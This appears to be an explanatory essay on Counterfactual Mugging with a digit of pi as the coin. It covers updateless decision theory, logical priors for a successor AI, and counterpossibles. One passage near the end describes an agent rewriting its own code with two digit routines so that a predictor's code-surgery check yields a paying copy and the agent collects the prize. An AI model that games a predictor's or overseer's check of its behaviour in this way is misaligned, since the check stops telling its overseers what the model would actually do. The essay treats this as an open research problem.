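# Counterfactual Mugging with a logical coin, and the logical prior a successor AI would need

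## What is Counterfactual Mugging, and what changes when the coin is a mathematical fact?

Counterfactual Mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how agents should choose. An honest and very reliable predictor, called Omega in the literature, asks an agent for money under a deal that the agent never had the chance to accept and can no longer profit from. Vladimir Nesov posed the problem in 2009 on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. In his first version, the outcome depends on a coin toss. Later that year he replaced the coin with a digit of pi. This makes the problem much harder, because a capable enough agent can calculate the digit, and it is then unclear in what sense the digit could have been different.

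### The game with an ordinary coin

In Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), Omega tells the agent that it tossed a fair coin and the coin came up tails, then asks for $100. If the coin had come up heads, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would hand over the $100 on tails. Omega can work out what the agent would do on tails even when the coin lands heads. Nothing else depends on the agent's answer.

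Before the toss, being an agent that pays looks like an excellent deal:

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950.

An agent that refuses gets nothing on heads and loses nothing on tails, so its expected gain is $0. Because the prize is much larger than the payment, paying has a higher expected gain even if the coin is far from fair, as long as the probability of heads is above 1 in 101, a little under one percent.

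After the toss, paying seems to be a pure loss of $100. Nesov's setup rules out several easy reasons to pay anyway. An agent that knew of the deal in advance could sign a contract with a third party to forfeit $1,000 if it ever refused Omega, which would make paying cheaper than refusing. But this agent learns of the game only after the coin has landed. It will never meet Omega again, so it has no reputation to protect. It also can't count on a copy of itself collecting the $10,000 in another branch of a quantum universe, because Nesov stipulates that the coin lands the same way in nearly all the branches.

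In most formal accounts of rational choice, an agent updates, meaning that it replaces its earlier probabilities with ones conditional on what it has just learned. An agent that updates on tails assigns heads probability 0. Its expected value is now 0 × $10,000 − 1 × $100 = −$100 for paying and $0 for refusing, so it refuses. This holds for causal decision theory, which rates an act by what it brings about, and for evidential decision theory, which rates an act by how good the news of having done it would be. *Updateless Decision Theory*, a reference page on the same forum, calls both theories dynamically inconsistent on this problem because an agent following either one refuses when Omega asks for the money, but would have seen the value of agreeing if asked beforehand.

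The readers who first commented on *Counterfactual Mugging* disagreed about whether to pay. One imagined the coin landing heads and Omega announcing that it would have handed over $10,000, but had simulated the agent's response to tails and found that the agent refused. Any agent would then wish it were the sort that pays on tails, and an agent that wants to be that sort should pay when the coin lands tails. Another reader replied that the coin has already landed, so the even chance is gone and handing over $100 does nothing to help the agent get the $10,000. That is correct, but a defender of paying can accept all of it, because the disagreement is about whether a decision should use the probabilities from before the toss or after it.

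### Choosing a policy before updating

A policy specifies what an agent does on each input it might receive. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) contrast two ways an agent can use its observations. It can condition on them and then look for the best act, or it can look for the best policy without conditioning on anything and then use its observations to determine which act that policy prescribes. Decision theories that use the second method are called "updateless".

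McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, puts the procedure into a few lines of mathematics. For every possible mapping f from inputs to outputs, the agent computes

EU(f) = Σ M(f, w) × U(w),

where the sum runs over the ways w that the world might go, U(w) is how much the agent values w, and M(f, w) is the probability of w if the agent implements f. Call the mapping with the highest total f\*. When an input X arrives, the agent returns f\*(X) and need not calculate any further. In Counterfactual Mugging the only input that matters is Omega's request, so there are two mappings to compare. "Pay when asked" scores $4,950 and "refuse when asked" scores $0, and the agent pays.

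The sum must use the probabilities from before the toss. An agent that compared whole policies only after updating on tails would still refuse, because "pay when asked" would score −$100. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) gives this as its main reason for preferring the word "updatelessness" to the more common "policy selection".

Updateless decision theory, or UDT, is Wei Dai's proposal along these lines. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai (2009) asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, which has access to its own source code S and a string X containing all its memories and sensory data, and must choose an output string Y. (Soares and Fallenstein name the philosopher David Gauthier as a forerunner, who argued in 1994 for choosing among whole policies.) UDT has a second component, and Counterfactual Mugging needs both. The agent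 treats its choice as the output of an algorithm, and supposes that the output changes wherever that algorithm matters, whether in its own body, in a copy of it, or in Omega's prediction. Without this, the agent would have no reason to think that its policy affects what Omega does after heads. Soares and Fallenstein report that nobody had yet found a fully satisfactory way to formalize this component.

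*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes an equivalent game that needs no magical being. Alice draws a card that is High or Low with equal chance, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is High, and Alice loses p² dollars. Bob's own payoffs make it best for him to state what he really believes, and he is good at reasoning about Alice. If she draws Low, showing the card brings p down to 0 and she loses nothing. But if she is someone who shows Low cards, then when she draws High, Bob infers the card from her silence, p goes to 1, and she loses a dollar. That policy loses her 50 cents on average. If she never shows her card, p stays at one half and she loses 25 cents whatever she draws. So before the draw she would want to commit to silence, even though showing a Low card would save her 25 cents. UDT, which Demski and Garrabrant describe as telling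 an agent to do whatever its earlier self would have committed to, recommends that she stay silent even with a Low card.

Soares and Fallenstein also argue that choosing policies can never do worse than updating. An agent that chooses policies can always choose the one that imitates updating, which is the best policy for most problems anyway, but an agent that updates cannot always imitate the best policy. This is right, but the argument compares expected payoffs calculated before any observation, and someone who thinks the agent should refuse to pay will object to using those payoffs.

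Another objection, from a reader's comment on *Counterfactual Mugging*, also shows the dependence on earlier probabilities. Suppose there is also a predictor called No-mega, who gives $10,000 to any agent that would have refused Omega. The reader asked why an agent should prepare for Omega and not for No-mega. Let p be the probability, before anything happens, that No-mega turns up instead of Omega. The paying policy is then worth (1 − p) × $4,950 and the refusing policy p × $10,000, so paying is better only if p is below about 0.33. UDT can handle this objection by including No-mega in the calculation. But an updateless agent's choices are still no better than its prior, the probabilities it starts from.

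The most common argument for UDT is about reflective consistency. An agent is reflectively consistent if it would keep its way of making decisions after thinking it over. The updating agent fails this test. If it could rewrite itself into an agent that pays, before the toss and before Omega inspects its code, it would do so at any price under $4,950. Soares and Fallenstein call decision theories that fail in this way "unstable under reflection". They argue that an AI with this defect would repair itself only incompletely. If Omega had copied the agent's source code before the rewrite, an agent that follows causal decision theory would see no point in rewriting, because nothing it does now can affect the old copy. *Updateless Decision Theory* adds that self-modification is itself risky, and that an AI has to analyse the next generation it may build as well as its own behaviour.

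### A digit of pi in place of the coin

Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009) keeps the game and changes the source of chance. Omega says that it has just found out that the 10,000th decimal digit of pi is 8, and since 8 is even it asks for $100. Had the digit been odd, it would have given $10,000 to an agent that pays when the digit is even. Nesov wrote the new version to attack the intuition that a coin could land either way but "a logical truth couldn't be either way". (Someone then has to say what an agent would have done if a false statement about pi were true, which is a problem in itself. Nesov's answer has Omega edit the agent's code.)

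Nesov treats the two games alike partly because the position of the digit can be thought of as the random element. The 10,000th digit is 8 and the 10,001st is 5, so an Omega that picked the position at random would in effect be tossing a coin. A commenter worried that Omega could look the digits up first and approach people only with the even ones, which would let it reliably extract money. Nesov answered that Omega is not trying to win, and that whether it runs the game does not depend on how the digit turns out. Without this condition, an agent that could not compute the digit could not justify giving even and odd equal weight.

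In the comments on his post, Nesov said he had changed his mind more than once about whether a human should pay, and that he was more confident about an AI acting on human preferences.

To see what changing the coin does, let N be a position very far out in the decimal expansion of pi, and let E be the sentence "digit N of pi is even". Assume E is true. Omega asks the agent for $100 if E is true, and pays the agent $10,000 if E is false and the agent would have paid the $100 if E were true.

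| | E holds | E fails |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that pays when asked | −$100 | +$10,000 |
| Agent that refuses when asked | $0 | $0 |

The builder is an AI that is too weak to compute digit N but is about to write a stronger successor that can. The builder has no reason to favour even over odd, so it gives E probability one half. It therefore values the paying policy at $4,950 and would like its successor to pay. The successor computes the digit, finds that it is even, and sees that paying costs $100.

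So far this matches the original game, with the builder in the agent's position before the toss and the successor in its position after. But a coin that lands tails could have landed heads, and an updateless agent can still use its prior, which gives heads a probability of one half. The successor learned E by calculation rather than observation, using axioms it had always accepted, and those axioms rule out an odd digit N. It is therefore unclear what probability its prior would give to an odd digit.

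### Probabilities for what a calculation could settle

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from axioms one already accepts. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, illustrates it with the 10^100th digit of pi. Most people would give each possible value a probability of about 1/10, and so a probability of about 1/2 that the digit is even. Yet the digit isn't random, and mathematicians haven't even proved that all ten digits appear equally often in pi. Mathematicians often make this kind of judgment. For example, 1/ln n is a reasonable guess at the probability that a large number n is prime before one tests it for divisors.

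These opinions are sensible, but they break the rules of probability. The statistician Leonard Savage noticed the difficulty in the 1960s. *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (Hacking, 1967) opens with his remark that a person who has to risk money on a remote digit of pi would have to compute the digit to comply fully with the theory of probability, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Hacking adds that the problem is entirely general. The theory requires people to act on all the logical consequences of what they know, and nobody can do that.

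Explaining where the requirement comes from takes a definite set of axioms, usually Peano Arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers with addition and multiplication. A proof in PA is a finite list of sentences, each either an axiom or a consequence of earlier lines by a rule of logic. "PA proves φ" means that some such list ends in φ, whether or not anyone has written it down. PA proves E because digit N can be calculated in finitely many steps, and each step can be turned into lines of a proof. The successor can find this proof, but the builder cannot.

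Now let P assign a probability to every sentence of arithmetic, and write ⊤ for a trivial truth such as 0 = 0. Following Yuan, P is coherent if it obeys these rules:

- P(⊤) = 1.
- If φ and ψ are equivalent, then P(φ) = P(ψ).
- P(φ) = P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not-ψ).

For an agent that is certain of PA's axioms, "equivalent" means that PA proves each sentence from the other. The result that Savage complained about then takes two lines:

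1. If PA proves φ, then φ is equivalent to ⊤, so P(φ) = P(⊤) = 1.
2. Putting ⊤ for φ and φ for ψ in the last rule gives 1 = P(φ) + P(not-φ), so P(not-φ) = 0.

Every theorem therefore has probability 1 and every disprovable sentence has probability 0, no matter how long the shortest proof is or who has seen it. Since PA proves E, P(E) = 1. The builder's probability of one half for E was incoherent even before the successor existed.

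This undermines the updateless solution. If an updateless agent has a coherent prior and compares policies without updating on anything, "pay when asked" scores 0 × $10,000 − 1 × $100 = −$100, so the agent refuses. It would pay only if its prior gave "digit N is odd" a probability above 1/101, but a coherent prior gives it 0. Demski and Garrabrant list the general difficulty among the open problems of decision theory under the name "logical updatelessness". UDT is formulated in terms of ordinary probabilities, and logical uncertainty does not fit that framework. It also remains unclear what should replace coherence. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), an invitation to working mathematicians, still describes the aim loosely, as assigning "something like probabilities" to statements that an agent has neither proved nor disproved.

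Coherent probabilities allow some uncertainty about arithmetic, but not the kind the builder has. A model of PA is any structure in which all of PA's axioms hold. The ordinary whole numbers are one model, and there are many stranger ones. Yuan cites a theorem, which he credits to Haim Gaifman, that a coherent assignment gives PA's axioms probability 1 exactly when it can be produced by drawing a model of PA at random and letting P(φ) be the chance that φ is true in it. E is true in every model, so drawing models at random never produces an odd digit N. Only sentences that PA neither proves nor disproves are true in some models and false in others.

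The best-known example is the sentence that PA is consistent, meaning that PA does not prove a contradiction. PA can express this as a statement about numbers because one can encode proofs as numbers. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which Levine derives in a footnote, PA can prove that statement only if PA is inconsistent. A coherent agent can therefore start out unsure whether PA is consistent, come to believe that it is, and update in the ordinary way by discarding the models in which the statement is false.

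An agent can't do the same with "digit N is odd". Adding that sentence to PA makes the theory inconsistent, because PA already proves that the digit is even. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, so this one proves both that Omega pays the $10,000 and that Omega pays nothing. The shortest proof of a contradiction may be very long, and an agent with little time to compute might never find one. The successor has already computed the digit, so it can derive the contradiction immediately.

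## Why would the builder want a successor that pays?

The builder wants a successor that pays because it has to write the successor's code before it can know digit N, when paying is still a very favorable bet. Vladimir Slepnev made this argument in March 2012 while discussing a problem that Wei Dai had just posted on LessWrong. Dai's problem involves two agents and no money, but it has the same structure and shows how much an agent can lose by knowing a digit of pi.

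### Two maximizers and a deal they never made

In *A problem about bargaining and logical uncertainty* (Dai, 2012), the reader wakes up as a paperclip maximizer, an agent that cares only about how many paperclips exist. Omega computed the millionth digit of pi, found that it was odd, and so made a universe that can produce either 10^10 paperclips or 10^20 staples, with the paperclip maximizer in control. If the digit had been even, Omega would have made a universe that can produce either 10^20 paperclips or 10^10 staples, with a staple maximizer in control. The paperclip maximizer confirms that the digit is odd. A staple maximizer then asks for control of the universe, arguing that before either of them knew the digit, both would have wanted a deal in which whoever ended up in control gave it to the other.

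| | Digit odd, paperclip maximizer in control | Digit even, staple maximizer in control |
|---|---|---|
| Whoever has control keeps it | 10^10 paperclips | 10^10 staples |
| Whoever has control hands it over | 10^20 staples | 10^20 paperclips |

At even odds, the deal is worth ½ × 10^20 = 5 × 10^19 paperclips to the paperclip maximizer. Without the deal it expects ½ × 10^10 = 5 × 10^9, which is ten billion times fewer. But it now knows that the digit is odd, so honouring the deal gets it no paperclips at all. (The deal also makes no sense unless the staple maximizer would have handed over control in its turn. A reply in the thread took this to be implied, since there is no point in trading with an unknown algorithm.)

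Dai found both answers uncomfortable. If the staple maximizer is right, agents should honour every deal they would have made if they hadn't known some of the logical facts they now know. Dai asked how far this goes, and whether it includes deals an agent would have made if it didn't know that 1 + 1 = 2. If the staple maximizer is wrong, it is unclear whether the two should have agreed to swap even before they knew the digit. In a more practical case that Dai gave, two people are building an AI together and must decide how much weight it gives to each one's goals. They don't yet know how powerful it will be or how efficiently it will serve each goal. They could set the weights now, and probably regret them later, or let the AI work out a fair bargain once it knows more. Or they could follow the staple maximizer's reasoning and bargain as if they knew even less than they do.

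Nesov's first answer was that the paperclip maximizer should keep the universe. He argued that agents that coordinate can use anything they all know, and that both maximizers can know the digit. Their joint plan should therefore favour the world consistent with that digit, where the staple maximizer has nothing to offer.

Dai replied by moving the decision earlier. Suppose Omega explains the setup before the paperclip maximizer can compute the digit, and offers to replace the maximizer with an AI that will later hand over control. Accepting gives an even chance of 10^20 paperclips, and declining gives an even chance of 10^10. Dai asked which decision theory would imply declining, and what would justify that.

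Nesov changed his mind several times over the following comments. He suggested that nothing was wrong, because knowing the digit makes the winner stronger and the loser weaker, so the loser's prize disappears. But it bothered him that knowing the digit seems to lower a player's prospects whatever the digit is. A player that doesn't know which side it is on can expect 5 × 10^19 of what it values, but once it knows, it can expect only 10^10 or nothing. He ended by saying that he no longer knew the correct decision, or how to think about such decisions.

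### Writing a successor as placing a bet

Slepnev simplified the problem by going back to Counterfactual Mugging, and he made the earlier moment of choice explicit by having one AI write another. He gave the argument first in the same thread and then in *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (Slepnev, 2012), a week after Dai's post. Put in terms of digit N, it runs as follows:

1. An agent with a good decision theory does whatever it would have precommitted to doing.
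2. Precommitting can be modelled as a decision problem in which an AI writes a successor.
3. Suppose the successor will face Counterfactual Mugging with a logical coin. The builder can't compute digit N, the successor can, and the successor's winnings and losses go to the builder.
4. For the purposes of this game, writing the successor means supplying one bit, which settles whether it pays if Omega asks.
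5. Supplying that bit is equivalent to accepting or refusing a bet that wins $10,000 if digit N is odd and loses $100 if it is even.
6. So an AI that is willing to bet on digits of pi will write a successor that pays. By step 1 it should also pay when it plays the game itself, even if it can already compute the digit.

The argument depends mostly on step 5. The builder has to choose between successors before it can find out the digit. A successor that pays gives it the payoffs of an ordinary wager, and one that refuses gives it nothing. At even odds, the wager is worth $4,950, as before.

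Step 1 is easier to doubt. A reader of *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* asked whether there was a proof that doing what one would have precommitted to always beats the alternatives. Another replied that there couldn't be, since the universe might punish agents for behaving that way. But the builder's choice doesn't depend on step 1, because the builder really is choosing in advance. LessWrong's reference page on Counterfactual Mugging reports general agreement that an agent that can precommit should do so, with dispute only about agents that didn't. A commenter on *Two Types of Updatelessness*, a later post on the same forum, noted that even an agent following ordinary expected utility theory would accept an offer to self-modify into a payer. So an agent that would refuse to pay Omega in person should still write a successor that pays.

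Slepnev himself suggested another way out: the argument might only show that it is strange to represent logical uncertainty with probabilities. An AI that assigns no probabilities to digits of pi would never reach step 5. But it would also have no basis for taking even a plain bet of $100 against $10,000 on a digit it knows nothing about.

A commenter on *A problem about bargaining and logical uncertainty* defended assigning probability one half to a single digit that is already fixed, pointing out that about half of all logical coins fall heads. If a builder writes a thousand successors, each of which plays on a different far-off digit, about 500 of the digits will be odd. The builder gains around 500 × $10,000 − 500 × $100 = $4,950,000 if all the successors pay when asked, and nothing if they all refuse. A reply in the thread objected that this brings in other games, while the thought experiment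 concerns only one. That may matter to a successor that knows its own digit, but it doesn't matter to the builder, which has the same information about the single digit as about each of the thousand.

Another commenter on Dai's problem considered an agent that finds itself refusing the deal. Designers with limited computing power who wanted paperclips would have built the maximizer to accept, so a maximizer that refuses has probably learned that its designers were luckier than they deserved to be. Their luck means more paperclips, but it doesn't make the design good, and the commenter thought that such an agent should still build its own successors differently.

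### A successor that computes the digit before deciding

The obvious objection is that the successor can calculate the digit. The builder doesn't know digit N, but it can write a program that computes it. One reader of *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* proposed including a function that returns the digit's parity and letting the payment depend on the result. Nesov had already argued more generally, in the earlier thread, that a policy can depend on a mathematical fact the builder can refer to but can't yet compute, just as it can depend on a future observation. At first Slepnev thought that this refuted his argument.

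It doesn't, because Omega asks for money only if digit N is even. The successor could follow any of four rules:

| Rule that the builder writes | What the successor does when Omega asks |
|---|---|
| Always pay | Pays |
| Compute the digit, pay only if it is even | Pays |
| Compute the digit, pay only if it is odd | Refuses |
| Never pay | Refuses |

There are four rules but only two ways to behave. A reader called Tyrrell pointed this out. In this puzzle, Omega's request is equivalent to the mathematical fact, so a rule about what to do when asked is already as conditional as a rule can be. Nesov objected that the builder doesn't know the parity when it writes the code. Tyrrell replied that it doesn't know whether Omega will ask, either. Once Omega has asked, the calculation only confirms what the request implied. (All this assumes that if the digit is odd, Omega works out what the successor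 would do on finding it even. It is a separate problem to say what that would involve, given that the successor's calculation would really come out odd.)

Nesov then agreed that there was only one bit, but he thought the builder should set it to "refuse". He argued that an agent that sees how a coin landed learns which of several possibilities it is in and still values them all, whereas an agent that learns a mathematical fact learns which of the possibilities exist. If Omega asks, the digit is even, so no world with an odd digit exists, and a prize in that world is worth nothing.

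The successor can reasonably value the bit this way, but the builder can't. The builder agrees that one of the two cases is impossible, but it can't ignore the odd case because it doesn't know that the digit is even. If it plans to ignore whichever case turns out to be impossible, it still gives each case a one-half probability of being the possible one. The expected value of paying is therefore $4,950 again, so the builder sets the bit to "pay".

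So the builder and the successor want the same thing, make no mistakes in arithmetic, and still disagree about one bit. *Naturalistic Logical Updates* (Demski, 2016), which credits the argument to Slepnev, sums up the result by saying that "dumb" agents don't want to become "smart" agents. The builder and the successor may be the same AI at different times. An AI that keeps proving theorems, and always bases its choices on everything it has proved, will come to refuse payments that it would earlier have committed to making. The builder's calculation doesn't settle the philosophical question of whether the smarter agent has any reason of its own to care about a case it knows to be impossible.

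### The probability that the successor needs

The builder could handle this one game by adding a line of code that tells the successor to hand over $100 whenever Omega asks. But it can't list in advance every deal the successor will meet, or every mathematical fact someone might base a deal on. So it would want to give the successor a general method, and the updateless method is the natural candidate. The remaining question is what prior an updateless successor would need in order to pay.

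Let q be the probability that the successor's prior gives to not-E, the sentence that digit N is odd. Suppose that E gets the remaining 1 − q. Then the policy of paying is worth

10,000q − 100(1 − q)

dollars, and the policy of refusing is worth 0. Paying is better only if

10,000q > 100(1 − q),

which simplifies to 10,100q > 100, or q > 1/101, the same threshold as with an ordinary coin. The builder's own value of one half is far above this, but a coherent prior sets q = 0.

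A bigger prize doesn't help. If Omega offers W dollars against a payment of C dollars, paying is better only if q > C/(W + C). With a prize of $1,000,000 and a payment of $100, the threshold drops to 1/10,001, but no finite prize brings it down to zero. A successor with a coherent prior has q = 0, so it will refuse to pay any amount, however large the prize.

So the prior must give E a probability below 1, even though the successor can prove E. In the $10,000 game, the probability must be below 100/101.

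A positive probability for not-E is enough only when the prize is large. Suppose Omega asks for $100 but offers only $150. At even odds the builder expects 0.5 × $150 − 0.5 × $100 = $25 from paying, so it wants a successor that pays. A successor whose prior gives not-E a probability of 0.1 would value the same policy at 0.1 × $150 − 0.9 × $100 = −$75, and would refuse. To make the builder's choice at every price, the successor needs a prior that gives not-E the builder's own probability of one half.

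*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* introduces the term "logical prior" for such an object. Slepnev compares it to the ordinary prior of an updateless agent, which encodes how much the agent's creator cares about different ways the physical world might be. A logical prior would do the same for different ways mathematics might turn out. The successor would have to keep following this prior forever, even when the fact in question had become as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4, which Slepnev called a very tall order. He returned to the idea in *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (Slepnev, 2013), written after a meeting at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the theory of safe AI. There he describes the prior as something the AI inherits from creators who lacked the power to do the calculations themselves.

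If the successor inherits its prior from the builder, it should push this kind of reasoning only as far as the builder's ignorance went, which answers Dai's question about how far to go. The builder already knows that 1 + 1 = 2, so it gains nothing from a version of the game in which Omega pays only if 1 + 1 is something else, and it would write a successor that refuses to play. A commenter on *A problem about bargaining and logical uncertainty* suggested much the same thing, that an AI may be as unsure about the digits of pi as its programmer was, and that a programmer who knows the first digit but not the millionth should precommit accordingly.

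In practice, there is no clear line between what the builder knows and what it doesn't. In an example from the discussion under *Two Types of Updatelessness*, the coin is whether some large number is prime. An agent that can't settle this can still run quick tests for small divisors and other signs, and each test changes the probability it assigns to the number being prime. It isn't clear how many tests it should run before choosing its policy. According to the same discussion, the agent should be ignorant enough to give Omega the money, but not so ignorant that it fails to understand the game and acts randomly. The discussion gives no rule for deciding how much the agent should know.

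The right value of q also depends on how Omega picks its sentences. Another comment there imagines an Omega that searches for complicated false statements and promises a prize if they are true. An agent shouldn't pay this Omega, even if the agent can't tell that any particular statement is false. A builder that knew of the search would set q close to zero for every sentence the search produced. If it thought fewer than 1 in 101 of those sentences were true, it would want a successor that refused the $10,000 game. The builder wants a successor that pays only where the builder, knowing what it knew, would have taken the bet.

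### A straight bet on the same digit

Now suppose that someone offers the successor an ordinary wager, which wins $200 if digit N is odd and loses $100 if it is even. Nobody predicts what the successor will do, and the offer comes whatever the digit is. Before the digit is known, the builder values the successor's options like this:

| What the successor does | Digit odd | Digit even | Value to the builder |
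|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts without computing | +$200 | −$100 | $50 |
| Declines without computing | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Computes, then accepts only if the digit is odd | +$200 | $0 | $100 |

Here the builder wants the successor to use its greater computing power. Computing the digit first is worth twice as much as accepting blindly, assuming the calculation uses almost no resources. Because the offer arrives whether the digit is even or odd, the successor can accept in one case and decline in the other, so the builder has two bits to set. The successor's choice if the digit is even doesn't affect what it wins if the digit is odd.

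This rules out some easy ways to get a successor that pays Omega. The builder could leave out the code for computing digits of pi, or make the successor treat E as a coin toss in everything it does. Either successor would pay in Counterfactual Mugging, but it would also accept the straight bet without computing the digit. That is worth $50 less to the builder than computing first, and since digit N is in fact even, the successor would lose $100. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* requires a decision theory under which the agent pays in Counterfactual Mugging with a digit of pi but still calculates the digit if someone offers it a straight bet. *Naturalistic Logical Updates* requires, more generally, that an agent with a logical prior behave just like an agent that updates on each theorem it proves, in situations that have no connection with impossible worlds.

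The straight bet also restricts how the prior's probabilities fit together. "Compute, then accept only if the digit is odd" earns its $100 only if the prior links the digit to the result of the calculation, so that in the cases where the digit is odd, the calculation returns "odd". Suppose a careless builder gave one half to "digit N is odd", gave one half to "the calculation returns odd", and treated the two as independent. The successor would then expect to accept and win a quarter of the time, and to accept and lose another quarter of the time. Computing first would be worth

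0.25 × $200 − 0.25 × $100 = $25,

which is less than the $50 from accepting blindly. By its own prior, the successor would have no reason to trust its arithmetic. Demski makes the general point in *Naturalistic Logical Updates*: a prior over impossible worlds is bound to include some nonsense, but it can't simply give one half to everything, because it needs enough structure to produce reasonable results.

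With the right prior, one procedure could handle both games. A commenter on *Two Types of Updatelessness* suggested that the agent spend a small, fixed amount of time choosing a program with high expected utility, and then run it. A program that pays Omega and computes the digit for straight bets would get the best score in both games, $4,950 in Omega's game and $100 in the straight bets. Slepnev's 2013 notes propose a similar algorithm, UDT1.5, which chooses a program instead of an act. Its prior has to give substantial probability to "digit N is odd", a statement that contradicts PA, while preserving enough of the rest of arithmetic that the agent can expect a program for computing digit N to return digit N.

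## What would the successor have done if the digit were odd?

The builder's $4,950 depends on a prediction that may not make sense. Omega owes the $10,000 only if digit N is odd and the successor would have paid on finding it even. But if the digit is odd, a successor that computes it correctly can't find it even, so Omega has to predict behaviour in an impossible situation. The successor has a similar problem in the actual case, where E is true. It can see a reason to pay only by considering what Omega would do if the digit were odd, which is also impossible.

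One reader of *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* concluded that the game is not well defined if the agent checks the digit for itself. If it never checks, Omega can lie to a simulated copy and see what the copy does. Omega could also ask what the agent would do if its calculation malfunctioned and returned the wrong parity, but then the agent has to doubt its own faculties. Slepnev accepted the point and wrote that each world looks impossible from the other, so stating the problem had become about as challenging as solving it. Dai thought that his own problem about the two maximizers escaped this, because its setup doesn't specify how the staple maximizer views the paperclip maximizer. That makes the problem easier to state, but a solution still has to work out that view.

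### Reasoning from an impossible premise

A counterpossible is a claim about what would follow if something impossible were true. Under the standard theory of counterfactuals, due to Stalnaker and Lewis, a counterfactual is true if its conclusion holds in the possible worlds most like ours where its premise holds. If the premise is impossible, there are no such worlds, and the claim counts as true whatever its conclusion is. Huang and Wen (2026), in *Stratified Counterpossible Logic*, illustrate this with Thomas Hobbes, who believed he had squared the circle. "If Hobbes had squared the circle, we would have been surprised" comes out true, but so does "if Hobbes had squared the circle, sick children in Afghanistan would have been cured". In the same way, "if digit N were odd, Omega would pay" and "if digit N were odd, Omega would not pay" would both be true.

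Some philosophers, including Timothy Williamson, accept this for the sake of a stronger logic. Others add impossible worlds to the theory so that some counterpossibles can be false. Huang and Wen divide the impossible worlds further. A world where gold has atomic number 50 still obeys classical logic, so people can reason about it as usual. Worlds that break classical logic go in a separate region, where each sentence is stipulated to be true or false and no rule connects one sentence to another. A case with all of PA's axioms and an odd digit N contains a contradiction, so it would belong in that region, and we would have to stipulate whether Omega pays.

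Yet some counterpossibles seem to have sensible answers. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, by Soares and Fallenstein, gives the example of P = NP, roughly the claim that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. If it were true, much of the cryptography that protects the internet would fail, and this seems reasonable to believe even if someone proves tomorrow that P and NP differ. But in purely formal terms, every conclusion follows from a falsehood, so no claim about what would follow could be better than any other. Soares and Fallenstein knew of no formal method for evaluating counterpossibles that suited decision theory, and they weren't sure that a satisfactory general method exists.

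*Functional Decision Theory* (2017) is more optimistic and calls the difficulty technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its denial is probably a contradiction. This is good evidence that the builder, which doesn't know the digit, can reason about either case. It is weaker evidence that the successor can, because the successor is more like a mathematician who has already read the proof. *Logical Induction* (2016) introduced an algorithm whose probabilities for mathematical sentences improve as it computes for longer. The paper gives intuitive reasons to expect such an algorithm to have reasonable beliefs about counterpossibles, but leaves the question open.

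### Editing the agent's code

Nesov's proposal in *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* avoids impossible worlds altogether. He looks at the game from Omega's side, using a digit that really is odd, the 10,001st, which is 5. Omega now has to find out whether the agent would have paid if this digit were even. Suppose the agent's code is

`if(Is_Odd(Pi(n))) then Give("$100");`

where Pi(n) is a procedure that calculates the nth digit. If Omega simply ran this code, the procedure would return 5, the test would succeed, and the agent would hand over $100. But that only shows what the agent does when the digit is odd. So Omega performs what Nesov calls surgery. It replaces the whole test with the value the test would have if the digit were even, which gives

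`if(false) then Give("$100");`

This program never pays, so Omega keeps the $10,000. That is the right result, because an agent with the original code would refuse whenever Omega asked. If the agent's rule had been to pay when the digit is even, the surgery would have replaced its test with "true", and the agent would have earned the $10,000.

A commenter asked what Omega would do with an agent that pays if a contradiction is provable. Nesov answered that the surgery puts no contradiction into the code. Omega deletes the call to Pi(10000) and writes 7 in its place, rather than making the call evaluate to 7, so the result is a valid but different program. He thinks people do the same when they imagine a coin falling the other way, replacing "heads" with "tails" in their picture of what they know.

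The coin is easier to replace than the parity of a digit because it appears in the agent's code as a single named item. The parity might be buried in obfuscated machine code where no one expression stands for it. Nesov's answer is that the meaning of the problem determines which parts of the program count as being about the digit. This tells Omega what to look for but not how to find it. A commenter on his post asked what 13 × 3 is if 3 × 3 is 8. The answer depends on how the multiplication is done. Someone using the school method gets 30 + 8 = 38, while a computer working in binary adds 13 to 26 and gets 39, because it never multiplies 3 by 3. Nesov replied, "Which 3*3?", meaning that the question makes sense only once it refers to a particular step in a particular system.

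Dai asked whether an Omega that can work out what an agent would do if the 10,000th digit of pi were odd could also work out what the agent would do if 0 were odd. He concluded that neither counterfactual has an objective answer and that Omega's answer depends on its source code. An agent that knew this code, and stood to gain enough, would rewrite itself so that the code gave the answer that earns the prize.

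For example, suppose the successor computes digit N with two separate routines, Omega's surgery reaches only one of them, and the successor pays only if the two results disagree. In the actual game both routines return "even" and the successor keeps its $100. If the digit were odd, Omega would change one result to "even", the other would still be "odd", and the edited successor would pay. The builder would value this successor at half of $10,000, or $5,000, which is $50 more than an honest payer. Dai thought the difficulty was quite general, and that no decision algorithm is reflectively consistent if reflective consistency has to cover problems like this one. Nesov disagreed. The digit is independent of most of what an agent knows, so its influence is fairly easy to isolate, while the parity of 1 affects nearly everything. He thought this made surgery on the parity of 1 much harder but no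 different in principle.

Dai also suggested a way to pay without believing that a mathematical truth could have been otherwise. If Omega runs an edited copy of the agent, an agent that sees its calculation return "even" can't tell whether the digit is even or it is the edited copy. It is unsure about its own source code, so it should act as if it didn't know the digit. This seems right for an agent that learns the digit only from the calculation. But the edited copy exists only if the digit is odd, and a coherent prior gives an odd digit probability 0. A successor with such a prior would conclude that it isn't the edited copy and refuse to pay.

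### Being even and being told so

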